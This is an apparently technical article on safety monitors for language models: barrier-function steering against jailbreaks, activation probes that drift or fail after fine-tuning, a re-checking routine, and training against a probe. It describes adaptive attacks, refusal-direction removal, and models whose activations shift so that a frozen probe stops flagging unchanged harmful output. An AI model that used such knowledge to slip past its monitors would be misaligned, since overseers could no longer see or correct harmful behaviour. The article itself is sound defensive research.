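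For example, suppose the activation is a single number a, B(a) = a, and α = 0.1. If a falls from 0.3 to −0.2, the condition requires a rise of at least 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The program replaces the fall of 0.5 with a rise of 0.02, which puts the activation at 0.32. But if a rises from −0.4 to −0.2, the rise of 0.2 already satisfies the condition, so the program leaves the activation at −0.2, on the unsafe side.

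### Results against attacks

Tran and colleagues tested four models on 80 harmful requests that they had not used in training. They also used an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that work while the protection is running. Each cell gives the percentage without BarrierSteer, then with it.

| Model | Nine known attacks: success | Adaptive attack: success | Harmless prompts refused | School maths problems solved |
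|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28 → 32 | 74 → 74 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20 → 21 | 64 → 63 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 42 → 43 | 21 → 21 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 28 → 29 | 25 → 13 |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the known attacks, whereas 5% to 24% still succeeded under SaP. Results on ordinary tasks were good except for Qwen's maths score, which fell by half, as it also did under SaP and two simpler steering methods. Scores on a general-knowledge test changed by less than two points.

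BarrierSteer requires little computation. Each correction takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for SaP. On one set of prompts, Qwen took 39 seconds to generate its answers with BarrierSteer, 35 without it and 102 with SaP.

The adaptive attack is a better test of a safety guarantee, and its results depend heavily on α. The paper gives α as 0.01 for these results, but its detailed figures show that the first three rows of the table come from α = 0.1. With α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded against Gemma 73% of the time, slightly more often than with no protection. With α = 0.2, Ministral refused 68% of harmless prompts and solved only 10% of the maths problems. Engineers would therefore have to tune α for each model, and perhaps again after each update.

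The same classifier labelled the training responses and judged whether the attacks had succeeded. If it missed some kind of harm, the barriers would probably not learn to detect that harm, and the results would not show the failure.

### What BarrierSteer's theorem guarantees

According to BarrierSteer's theorem, a correction keeps a safe activation safe and shrinks an existing violation to at most e^(−α) times its previous size at each step. A violation could therefore take seven tokens to halve with α = 0.1 and 69 with α = 0.01, by which time the model may have written several harmful sentences.

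The theorem also assumes that the activation moves smoothly in whatever direction the controller chooses. The program instead makes one jump per token. It evaluates B at the new activation but applies the movement from the previous activation, so the condition may not hold where the movement starts if the boundary is curved.

The model's structure also limits the controller. A correction at layer 20 directly affects only later layers. The next token's activation at layer 20 depends on earlier layers, so the correction can influence it only by changing which token the model picks. BarrierSteer therefore has to check each new activation separately, whereas a cart that moves inward at one step starts the next step from its new position.

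Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no worst-case guarantee. Such a guarantee would require barriers that match the safety of the text for every possible prompt and response. Later layers may turn an activation into harmful text even when it is on the safe side of the learned boundary.

Another of their experiments suggests that the success of the method does not depend closely on the theorem. They trained 14 separate barriers on Qwen, each for one category of harm, such as fraud or violence. Harmful responses fell from 22.8% to 4.7% with a single barrier, on average, and to 0.9% with all 14 combined. The formula for combining K barriers is

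B = −(1/κ) · ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb_K)),

where a large κ makes B close to the lowest barrier value. The best results came from κ values of 0.1 or less, and the 0.9% used κ = 0.01. At that setting, an activation that scores 10 on all 14 barriers has a combined value of about −254. The theorem's safe set may then contain hardly any activations, or none. With κ at 5 or above, where B follows the learned boundaries much more closely, 8% to 9% of responses were harmful. The improvement may therefore come mostly from pushing activations hard once any barrier turns negative, and not from keeping them inside a certified region. All of these runs used α = 1, a strength at which Qwen had refused 77% of harmless prompts in the earlier tests.

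### A strict margin in an idealised transformer

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) treats the layers of a transformer, the standard design of language models, as time steps instead of its tokens. It models the token representations as changing continuously from the first layer to the last. A controller adjusts only the first token, which affects the others through attention. The aim is to keep the last token, which determines the next word, below a toxicity threshold.

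They prove that the first token gives the controller enough influence for almost every choice of attention weights. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) summarises this by saying that a toxicity classifier defines a control barrier function for almost every choice of a model's weights. But the result holds for each state separately, and the weights for which it fails may differ from state to state. Suppose that control fails when a weight w equals the state x. Then only one value of w fails at any given x, but every w fails at some x. Engineers therefore have to check the condition for a particular trained model across the whole region in which they want the guarantee, and again after fine-tuning.

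Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, keep this model but require a minimum distance from the threshold. Let h be the threshold minus the toxicity score, and ε the smallest permitted value of h. Their *barrier Lyapunov function* is

V(h) = ln(h / (h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.4 at h = 0.3, 1.1 at h = 0.15 and 2.4 at h = 0.11. The controller keeps V bounded, so h can never reach ε. If h starts at 0.4 and the target distance is 0.3, h never falls below 0.3.

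This result is stronger than BarrierSteer's but requires more assumptions. The toxicity classifier must be smooth, and its score must always respond to small changes in the last token. The controller must act continuously and with unlimited force. The initial state must also satisfy a condition on how fast h is changing, which some prompts will violate.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated transformer with two tokens, each represented by a point on a circle. The median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter, but the controller used 56 times as much effort. In 2 of 150 runs (1.3%), h fell below ε despite the proof, possibly because the simulated controller acted at intervals instead of continuously. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models, which have separate layers and pick tokens at random.

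### Comparison with a robot's certificate

| What the proof needs | Robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | position, speed and other physical quantities | text, or activations whose meaning depends on the weights |
| Dynamics | equations of motion, or a model with a bounded error | exact for text, a rough local approximation for activations |
| Unsafe set | an explicit region, such as positions beyond 1 | harmful text, known only from labelled examples |
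| Margin | a verifier can establish it for every state | known only on sampled activations |
| Fallback | brakes or a verified controller | stopping, or a fixed refusal |

The lack of an exact unsafe set is the most basic problem because better verification cannot solve it. Engineers can measure whether a cart has passed position 1, but whether instructions are harmful may depend on who is asking and why. Even a perfect proof about a learned boundary would not show that the boundary is in the right place.

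The margin is missing partly because the activations have too many dimensions to cover with a grid. Each of Qwen's activations at layer 20 contains 1,536 numbers, so a grid with five points per axis would need more than 10¹⁰⁷³ points. A statistical bound avoids the grid but covers only prompts drawn at random from the same source as the test prompts. It doesn't cover prompts that an attacker chooses deliberately, as in the adaptive attack.

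The fallback is the easiest part to supply. A chatbot can stop and print a prewritten refusal, much as the robot arm could lock its brakes. This works whatever the model's weights are, provided a monitor triggers it in time, but the user gets no help with the task. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) instead proposes a fallback policy that steers the system back to safety. But the paper derives both the fallback and the monitor from the same learned safety function, so one error could disable both.

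If a language model sends commands to a physical machine, a barrier filter can correct them before the machine carries them out, as the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes. The certificate then concerns the machine's motion, and the language model has the same role as any other policy whose actions are filtered. Developers can fine-tune the model without a new proof if the usual conditions on the filter hold.

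### What fine-tuning does to the boundary

Fine-tuning a language model can change what an activation means, because the model's weights produce it, whereas retraining a cart's policy does not change what "position 0.9" means. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) notes that SaP learns its constraints over frozen activations. BarrierSteer's boundaries are likewise specific to the model that produced the training data.

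Suppose that in the old model harmful text produces an activation of −1 and harmless text produces +1, and that B(a) = a. If fine-tuning shifts every activation up by 1.2, harmful text now produces 0.2. B is then positive at every token of a harmful response, so BarrierSteer's condition holds and it makes no corrections. If fine-tuning instead shifted every activation down by 1.2, harmless text would produce −0.2, and BarrierSteer would start correcting ordinary answers.

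The model's behaviour may not reveal such a change. In an extreme case, new weights could reverse the sign of every activation at layer 20 and reverse it back in the next layer. The model would still write the same text, but the barrier would classify harmful text as safe and harmless text as unsafe.

The margin formula still gives a tolerance in principle. If B is at most −m on the activations of harmful text and has Lipschitz constant L, it stays negative on that text as long as fine-tuning moves each activation by less than m/L, which is 1 in the example above. But engineers can measure this movement only on texts they have, and the activations of harmful texts they did not collect may move further. How much monitors degrade in practice has to be tested empirically. Training a model directly against its barrier could move the activations of harmful text across the boundary faster than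 ordinary fine-tuning does.

CBF-LLM avoids this problem because its classifier takes text as input, and updating the model doesn't change what text means. Its guarantee about the classifier's score therefore holds after any change to the model's weights, as long as an admissible token still exists. But the fine-tuned model may write in a style that the classifier scores inaccurately, just as a new policy can take a robot to states where nobody tested its filter.

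Developers can refit BarrierSteer's barriers after each update. With two data-centre graphics processors, Tran and colleagues needed 15 to 60 minutes to extract the activations and at most 10 minutes to train the barriers, depending on the model. This is quick enough to repeat often, though developers would also need to generate and label new responses and test the refitted barriers against new attacks. Refitting updates the classifier but, unlike recertifying a robot, does not restore a proof.

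## Do monitors of a language model still work after it is fine-tuned?

After fine-tuning, a model's activations usually still contain the information a monitor needs, but a monitor fitted to the old activations may misclassify the new ones. Even if it still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, it may start to raise far too many alarms, or too few. Most of the evidence concerns *activation probes*, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Unlike BarrierSteer's barriers, which also take activations as input, a probe only raises an alarm and does not change them.

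### How an activation probe works

To train a probe, a developer needs prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The language model processes each prompt, and the developer records its activations at one layer, usually near the middle of the network. A *linear probe* takes the activation a, either averaged over the prompt's tokens or from the last token alone, and calculates a score

s = w·a + b.

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, 2 and 1, that the weights w are 1.5 and −0.5, and that the constant b is −1. The score s is then 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts this score into a probability of 0.82 that the prompt is harmful. The training penalty is −ln 0.82, or about 0.2, if the prompt is labeled "harmful", and −ln 0.18, or about 1.7, if it is labeled "harmless". Training adjusts w and b to lower the average of these penalties, as it does for a barrier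 function.

The developer then chooses a threshold, and the probe raises an alarm whenever the score reaches it. To flag 1% of harmless prompts, the developer can score 1,000 harmless prompts not used in training and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The threshold determines the monitor's *operating point*, meaning its false-alarm rate and the share of harmful prompts it detects.

Probes need little extra computation because the language model already computes the activations they read. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best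 were about as accurate as the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google drew on these findings for the probes it has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

Probes can fail even if the model never changes. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. The way an unchanged model is run matters much less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) varied the numerical precision and the number of prompts processed together, and only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts on prompts changed. On text that the model was generating, 2.8% changed, mostly because small rounding differences led the model to write different words.

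An update to the weights can spoil a probe's ranking of prompts, its threshold, or both. The usual measure of ranking is the *AUROC*, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. Suppose two harmful prompts score 3 and 1, and two harmless ones score 2 and 0. Three of the four harmful–harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. If an update adds 5 to every score, the AUROC is still 0.75, but a threshold of 2.5, which used to flag only the harmful prompt that scored 3, now flags all four prompts.

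### How often updates spoil the ranking

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them again after changing the models. The probes were *frozen*, meaning they stayed the same while the model changed. The tests covered four kinds of monitor, six layers, twelve kinds of update and five random seeds. Excluding quantized versions that were not available for Gemma, this gave 2,520 pairs of a probe and an update.

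*Quantization* stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that needs few computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices to add to them. Developers can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the weights. *QLoRA* applies LoRA to a quantized model.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
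|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Results were almost identical whether the LoRA adapter was kept separate or merged into the weights, so the damage came from the change in weights, not from how the model ran. Duan suggests that quantization does little harm because, unlike fine-tuning, it is designed to preserve the model's outputs, which also preserves most of the activations.

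Results varied as much between monitors as between updates. Probes that detect personal information had a large drop, of at least 0.05, in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal probes, which separate unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe. These percentages include quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. After fine-tuning alone, more than 80% of personal-information probes had a large drop, compared with at most 12% of refusal probes.

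The purpose of the fine-tuning is a poor predictor of which monitor will fail. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to remove personal information, which may partly explain why the privacy probes did so badly. But three others trained it to refuse harmful requests, and the refusal probes mostly kept working. The privacy probes may also be fragile because privacy depends on small details, such as whether a text contains a real telephone number.

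The study covers only two fairly small models, and each probe was trained on at most about 600 examples. Production probes trained on more data could be more robust. However, in a smaller check on 12 cases, probes that read the model's answers lost 0.082, while those that read the prompts lost 0.030, so results for prompts may understate the problem for monitors that read a model's output.

### Refitting or realigning a probe

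The most direct repair is to *refit* the probe by training it again on the updated model's activations. This needs labelled examples, but developers can reuse the old ones if they kept the text. In 42 cases Duan checked, refitting recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The old probe had failed because the model now represented the same distinction differently. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) supports this explanation. Probes that detect whether a statement is true made fewer errors when fitted to fine-tuned versions of the OLMo-3 models than when fitted to the original versions, whatever the number of training labels.

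Refitting recovered less in a test of reinforcement learning. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model as it learned to write code. Their prompts assigned tasks to several names, and a probe had to identify the task that belonged to one of them. A frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. The other half may have remained because the model kept less of the information or because a linear probe could no longer extract it. The figures are not directly comparable with Duan's, because this probe did not detect harm and was scored by accuracy rather than AUROC. They do show that refitting may not fully restore a probe's accuracy, so a refitted probe also needs to be tested.

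*Realignment* keeps the old probe and transforms the new activations to suit it. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a linear map from the new activations to the corresponding old ones. The developer then applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In the earlier example, where the new weights reverse the sign of every activation at layer 20, the map would reverse the signs back. The method needs no labels, but it needs the old model or a record of its activations.

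Duan tried realignment on 216 cases. In 105, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient because a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC back above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.60 could therefore pass at 0.71. But the average results were much better than this minimum. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan shuffled the pairs of activations before fitting the map, the probes got much worse, so the repair depended on pairing activations from the same prompt.

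### Thresholds that fail while the ranking holds

A small shift in scores can change the false-alarm rate a great deal because the threshold lies far out in the tail of the scores for harmless prompts. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts. The table shows what happens if an update moves every score by the same amount.

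| Shift in every score | False alarms | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

A change in spread has a similar effect. If the mean of the harmless scores stays at 0 but their standard deviation grows to 1.5, the threshold flags 6% of them.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on 16 public updates to models with up to nine billion parameters. They tested two of the updates again with a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 tests. In each test, they trained a probe on the older model to detect harmful prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the newer model. They averaged the results over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts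 between setting the threshold and testing it.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests, fell by more than half in one, and did neither in the other seven. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so Duan's criteria, which use only the AUROC, would not have flagged any of the 18 probes. The table shows six of the tests. An "instruct" model is a base model that its developer has fine-tuned to follow instructions.

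| Update | False alarms, relative to before | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | × 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | × 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | × 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training stage | × 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
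| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The first factor is larger than 15.12/1.01 because it averages the ratios from the separate divisions.)

In the ten tests where false alarms at least doubled, the probe also detected more harmful prompts, because the scores of harmful prompts had risen too. Such a monitor is inconvenient but not dangerous. At a false-alarm rate of 15.12%, it would flag about 151,000 of every million harmless prompts instead of 10,000. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous are affected most. One of the Mistral probes flagged 5% of a set of such prompts before the update and 48% after.

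The last row of the table is more worrying because the Mistral probe missed 26% of harmful prompts before the update and 63% afterwards. Its false alarms almost disappeared, so an operator who tracked only complaints from blocked users would think the monitor had improved. This was the only test of its kind, so we can't estimate how often updates have this effect.

The results weakly suggest that turning a base model into an instruct model disturbs thresholds more than later updates do. False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first phase of the study, most of which involved that step. In the second phase, which mostly began from instruct models, the false-alarm rate left the permitted range in only three of nine tests. But Shire and Kim also changed the prompt format between the phases, so they cannot tell which difference mattered.

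In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves. Training for 25 steps on safety examples raised false alarms to 21 times the target at the worst layer, compared with 1.6 times for 25 steps on general instructions. Training for 100 or 400 steps did less damage than training for 25. Each result comes from a single training run, but the comparison suggests that developers should check their monitors even after brief fine-tuning, especially when it was meant to make the model safer.

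Allowing the monitor to flag more harmless prompts helps only a little. With the threshold set to flag 5% of them, fine-tuning still doubled or halved that rate in six of the 18 tests.

It is unclear why Duan found so many probes with spoiled rankings when Shire and Kim found none. The two studies used different models and training data, and Shire and Kim don't explain the difference in results. One possible reason is that they chose the best layer for each probe and trained the probe on 3,200 prompts, whereas Duan tested the same six layers for every monitor and had fewer examples. At other layers, Shire and Kim also saw the AUROC fall by as much as 0.106.

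### Checking and resetting the threshold

A developer can check a threshold after an update without collecting new labels by reusing the harmless prompts that originally set it. The developer runs these prompts through the updated model, scores them with the old probe, and counts how many scores reach the threshold. But with 1,000 prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the expected count is only ten, and chance alone could easily make it five or fifteen.

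The check that Shire and Kim propose uses all 1,000 scores. It calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ, assumes that they follow a normal distribution, and estimates the false-alarm rate at the threshold T as

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose that the mean has moved from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. With T = 2.33, the estimated rate is 1 − Φ(1.525), or about 6.4%. The check raises an alarm if the estimate has at least doubled or at least halved, so it would do so here.

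They tested the check on 156 combinations of an update and a layer. It caught 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and it passed 90% of the rest. A check based on the AUROC caught only 2%. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the normal estimate, catching 94% and passing 89%. A general statistical test for any change in the scores caught 97% but passed only 54% of the harmless cases, since many changes in the scores hardly affect the tail.

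If the false-alarm rate is wrong, the developer can reset the threshold so that 1% of the stored prompts again reach it. In the example where every score rose by 1, the new threshold would be 3.33, which restores both the 1% false-alarm rate and the 75% detection rate. In nine tests by Shire and Kim, resetting brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting does not always restore the detection rate, however. The worst-affected Mistral probe originally detected 40% of harmful prompts but only 35% after the reset, because it had become slightly worse at ranking prompts.

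The stored prompts have to resemble the harmless prompts that users send. A developer could instead choose a threshold that flags the same share of recent traffic as before. Recent traffic is always up to date, but the share flagged depends on how many users are misbehaving. Suppose that 1% of prompts are harmful, and that the monitor detects 75% of these and flags 1% of the others, so that it flags about 1.7% of all traffic. If harmful prompts increase to 5% of traffic and the developer keeps the flagged share the same, the monitor can detect at most 35% of them, even if it raises no false alarms. When Shire and Kim simulated the same increase on their main set of prompts, detection fell to between 21% and 23%.

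### Why realignment does not fix the threshold

Realignment restored the ranking in Duan's tests, but the old threshold may still be wrong for the realigned scores. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on three groups of nine updates. *Ridge regression* finds the linear map that best predicts the old activations, with a penalty on large coefficients. The *Procrustes* method allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths. The false-alarm rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with the Procrustes method.

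A likely reason is that both methods are designed to reproduce typical activations, while the false-alarm rate depends on the 1% of harmless prompts with the highest scores. Regression also tends to pull extreme predictions towards the average. If this reduces the spread of scores by 20%, a threshold of 2.33 flags 0.2% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, even though the ranking stays the same. Shire and Kim's own tests of this explanation gave mixed results, so it may be incomplete. A developer who realigns a probe should measure its false-alarm rate afterwards and reset the threshold if necessary.

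### Probes that compare a prompt with examples

Another approach is to make the probe depend less on the exact activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) uses a fixed set of example prompts, called *anchors*. The probe's input is the list of angles between a new prompt's activation and each anchor's activation. Suppose the prompt's activation is (1, 0) and an anchor's is (1, 1), so the angle between them is 45 degrees. If an update rotates both activations by 30 degrees or doubles their length, the angle is still 45 degrees, whereas an ordinary probe would receive different numbers.

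They trained probes to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. One type of anchored probe used activations from a single layer, and another joined activations from six layers into one list before calculating the angles. The table shows how much AUROC each probe lost across four versions of the fine-tuning.

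| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

The six-layer probes lost much less than ordinary ones on both models. The single-layer probes did better than ordinary probes on the smaller model but worse on the larger one. This suggests that much of the benefit came from combining layers rather than from the anchors. The experiment did not include an ordinary six-layer probe, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

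The rotation argument does not fully explain the results either. Bakker and Louizos compared each prompt's new activation with the anchors' old activations, so an update that rotated all the activations would have changed the angles. When they recalculated the anchors with the updated model, the six-layer probes on the larger model did slightly worse. On the smaller model, the probes lost an additional 0.025 to 0.029 AUROC after fine-tuning on 512 examples. The experiment measured only AUROC after updates, so it does not show whether an anchored probe's threshold would still work.

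Anchored probes can sometimes work on a different model. A probe for detecting unsafe answers to real chat prompts achieved an average AUROC of 0.84 on models similar to those used to develop it and 0.88 on OLMo-3-7B, but only 0.67 on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe that predicted whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, hardly better than guessing. A probe trained on that model scored 0.79, so the model contained information that the transferred probe failed to detect. Developers who switch to another family of models therefore still need labelled examples to test whether the old monitor works.

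### A routine for re-checking a monitor

These results suggest a routine like the acceptance gate for robot controllers, in which the old version stays in service until the new one passes. Unlike that gate, this routine tests the monitor on sample prompts and doesn't prove anything about other prompts.

1. *Keep the test prompts.* Before deployment, the developer stores the harmless prompts that set the threshold and a separate set of labelled harmful prompts. The text matters more than the old scores, because each new model has to process it again.
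2. *Measure at the threshold in use.* After every change to the weights, the developer runs both sets through the new model with the old probe and threshold. The harmless prompts give the false-alarm rate, the harmful ones give the detection rate, and together they give the AUROC.
3. *Reset the threshold if only the false-alarm rate has moved.* The developer then measures detection again, since a reset can lower it.
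4. *Refit the probe if the ranking has fallen.* If the old labelled training prompts are no longer available, realignment may help. Either repair requires a new threshold and another test.
5. *Hold back the update if detection is still too low.* The developer can then try another layer or add a classifier that reads the text itself.

Checking a monitor after an update requires harmful prompts, because the update might reduce detection by lowering the scores of harmful prompts while leaving those of harmless prompts unchanged. Reporting detection separately for each kind of harm also helps. For example, if a monitor detects 75% of each of ten equally common kinds and an update makes it miss one kind completely, overall detection falls only to 67.5%, which could pass for an ordinary fluctuation.

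The sample has to be large enough for the target rate. With 10,000 harmless prompts instead of 1,000, a 1% false-alarm rate should produce about 100 false alarms, and the actual count will usually be within about 20 of that. Detection is easier to measure because the target rate is much higher. With 400 harmful prompts and a detection rate of 75%, the estimate is usually within about four percentage points of the truth. The developer can't test the probe on the prompts used to refit it, for the same reason that engineers can't keep adjusting a robot controller on the same test states.

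Duan also trained a model to predict, before an update, which probes the update would damage. When a developer can re-test only 30% of the probes, choosing them with this model catches up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods do. Most developers could re-test every probe, since each takes only one pass of the stored prompts through the new model, but the predictions could help a company with hundreds of monitors decide where to start. After quantization, a quick check of the ranking seems to be enough, although Shire and Kim did not test the effect on thresholds.

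Anyone who can tamper with the update or the stored prompts may be able to defeat these checks, so developers should protect both and keep some of the harmful test prompts secret. The routine may also be unreliable if the fine-tuning used the probe's own score, because that score can then fall while the harmful behaviour continues, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns.

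## What happens when a model is trained against its own monitor?

Ordinary fine-tuning does not use the monitor's score, so a frozen probe fails only if the activations happen to drift in a way that makes it inaccurate. If a developer adds the score to the training loss, gradient descent favours any weight change that improves it. Such a change may improve the model's behaviour, or it may leave the behaviour the same and shift the activations so that the monitor no longer flags it.

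Suppose a probe raises an alarm at scores above 0, and harmful answers score 2 on average while harmless ones score −2. If training lowers every score by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. The average harmful answer no longer raises an alarm, although the model may write the same text as before. With a linear probe, training on the score pushes the model's activations at every step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Accidental drift would seldom move them so far in exactly that direction.

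### Training on a probe's score

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, tests whether such training can still improve behaviour. At each step, the model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. The probe gives every token of these answers a score z, which is positive if the token looks harmful. Training then adjusts a LoRA adapter to reduce

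average of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL.

The first term is the probe loss. A token that scores 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.5, and one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6. The penalty reaches zero only at a score of −1, so an answer has to clear the boundary by a margin, much as a barrier function has to satisfy its conditions with a margin.

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the original, or base, model on ordinary requests. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the base model gives two possible next words 80% and 20%, and the new model gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.19. The researchers multiplied the divergence by β, which they set to 4 or 16 depending on the model, so this example would add 0.8 or 3.1 to the loss. As in elastic weight consolidation, the penalty discourages change but does not prevent it.

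The researchers froze the probe in some runs and refitted it after every step in others, using the same labelled texts as before. They also compared a single linear probe with a group of 16 non-linear probes that flags a token if any of them does. Such a group encloses the permitted activations in a region with many faces, like SaP's polytope.

The harmfulness experiments needed models that comply with harmful requests, so the researchers used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and Llama 3 8B Instruct, after removing its tendency to refuse. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers, and probes fitted to examples of honest and deceptive answers. Training lasted 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty.

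### Frozen and refitted probes

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the models remained harmful. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much an answer helps with a harmful request, stayed above 0.40 for both models and every kind of probe. With refitted probes, the score fell substantially while performance on ordinary tasks stayed close to that of the base models.

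The frozen probe failed in the same way as in the example above. During the first five training steps, Llama's activations for harmful and harmless answers shifted in the same direction across the probe's boundary. The two groups were still separate, but both were now on the side that the probe classifies as harmless.

Refitting the probe keeps a uniform shift from evading it, because the shift also moves the activations of the stored texts. In the example, a refitted probe would put its boundary midway between −5 and −1, at −3 on the old scale, and harmful answers would again score 2 above it. The model can lower the score for good only if its answers produce activations like those of harmless text, and writing harmless text is one way to do that. Over training, the refitted linear probe's weights turned by up to about 90 degrees, so its final direction had little in common with its initial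 one.

Honesty also improved on the MASK benchmark, in which a model is first asked plainly what it believes, then pressured to claim otherwise. Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a refitted linear probe, 0.70 with the 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. With 100 prompts, chance could easily explain the difference between the last two figures, but not the overall gain. The researchers also used these prompts to choose the best checkpoint from each run, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated. They considered only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the base model's average score on general knowledge, school maths and following instructions.

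### What the trained models write

A probe loss penalises bad answers without specifying a good one, and at the chosen checkpoints at most 1% of answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama's answer described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. When asked for a program that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, it wrote a plausible-looking script that would not work. Many other answers, especially Mistral's, were broken text, such as a list of numbers with nothing beside them.

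StrongREJECT gives all of these answers a low score because they don't help with the harmful request, but some would be poor answers in a real product. One reply to a request about driving someone to suicide opened with enthusiasm for the idea, then listed warning signs and recommended professional help. In the honesty experiments, by contrast, Qwen's answers stayed coherent, and it typically challenged the false claim it had been asked to defend.

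The shortage of refusals made the models trained with refitted probes less vulnerable to one attack. An attacker with access to a model's weights can often remove its refusals by deleting a single direction from its activations. Doing so raised the ordinary Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with refitted probes by only −0.03 to +0.07.

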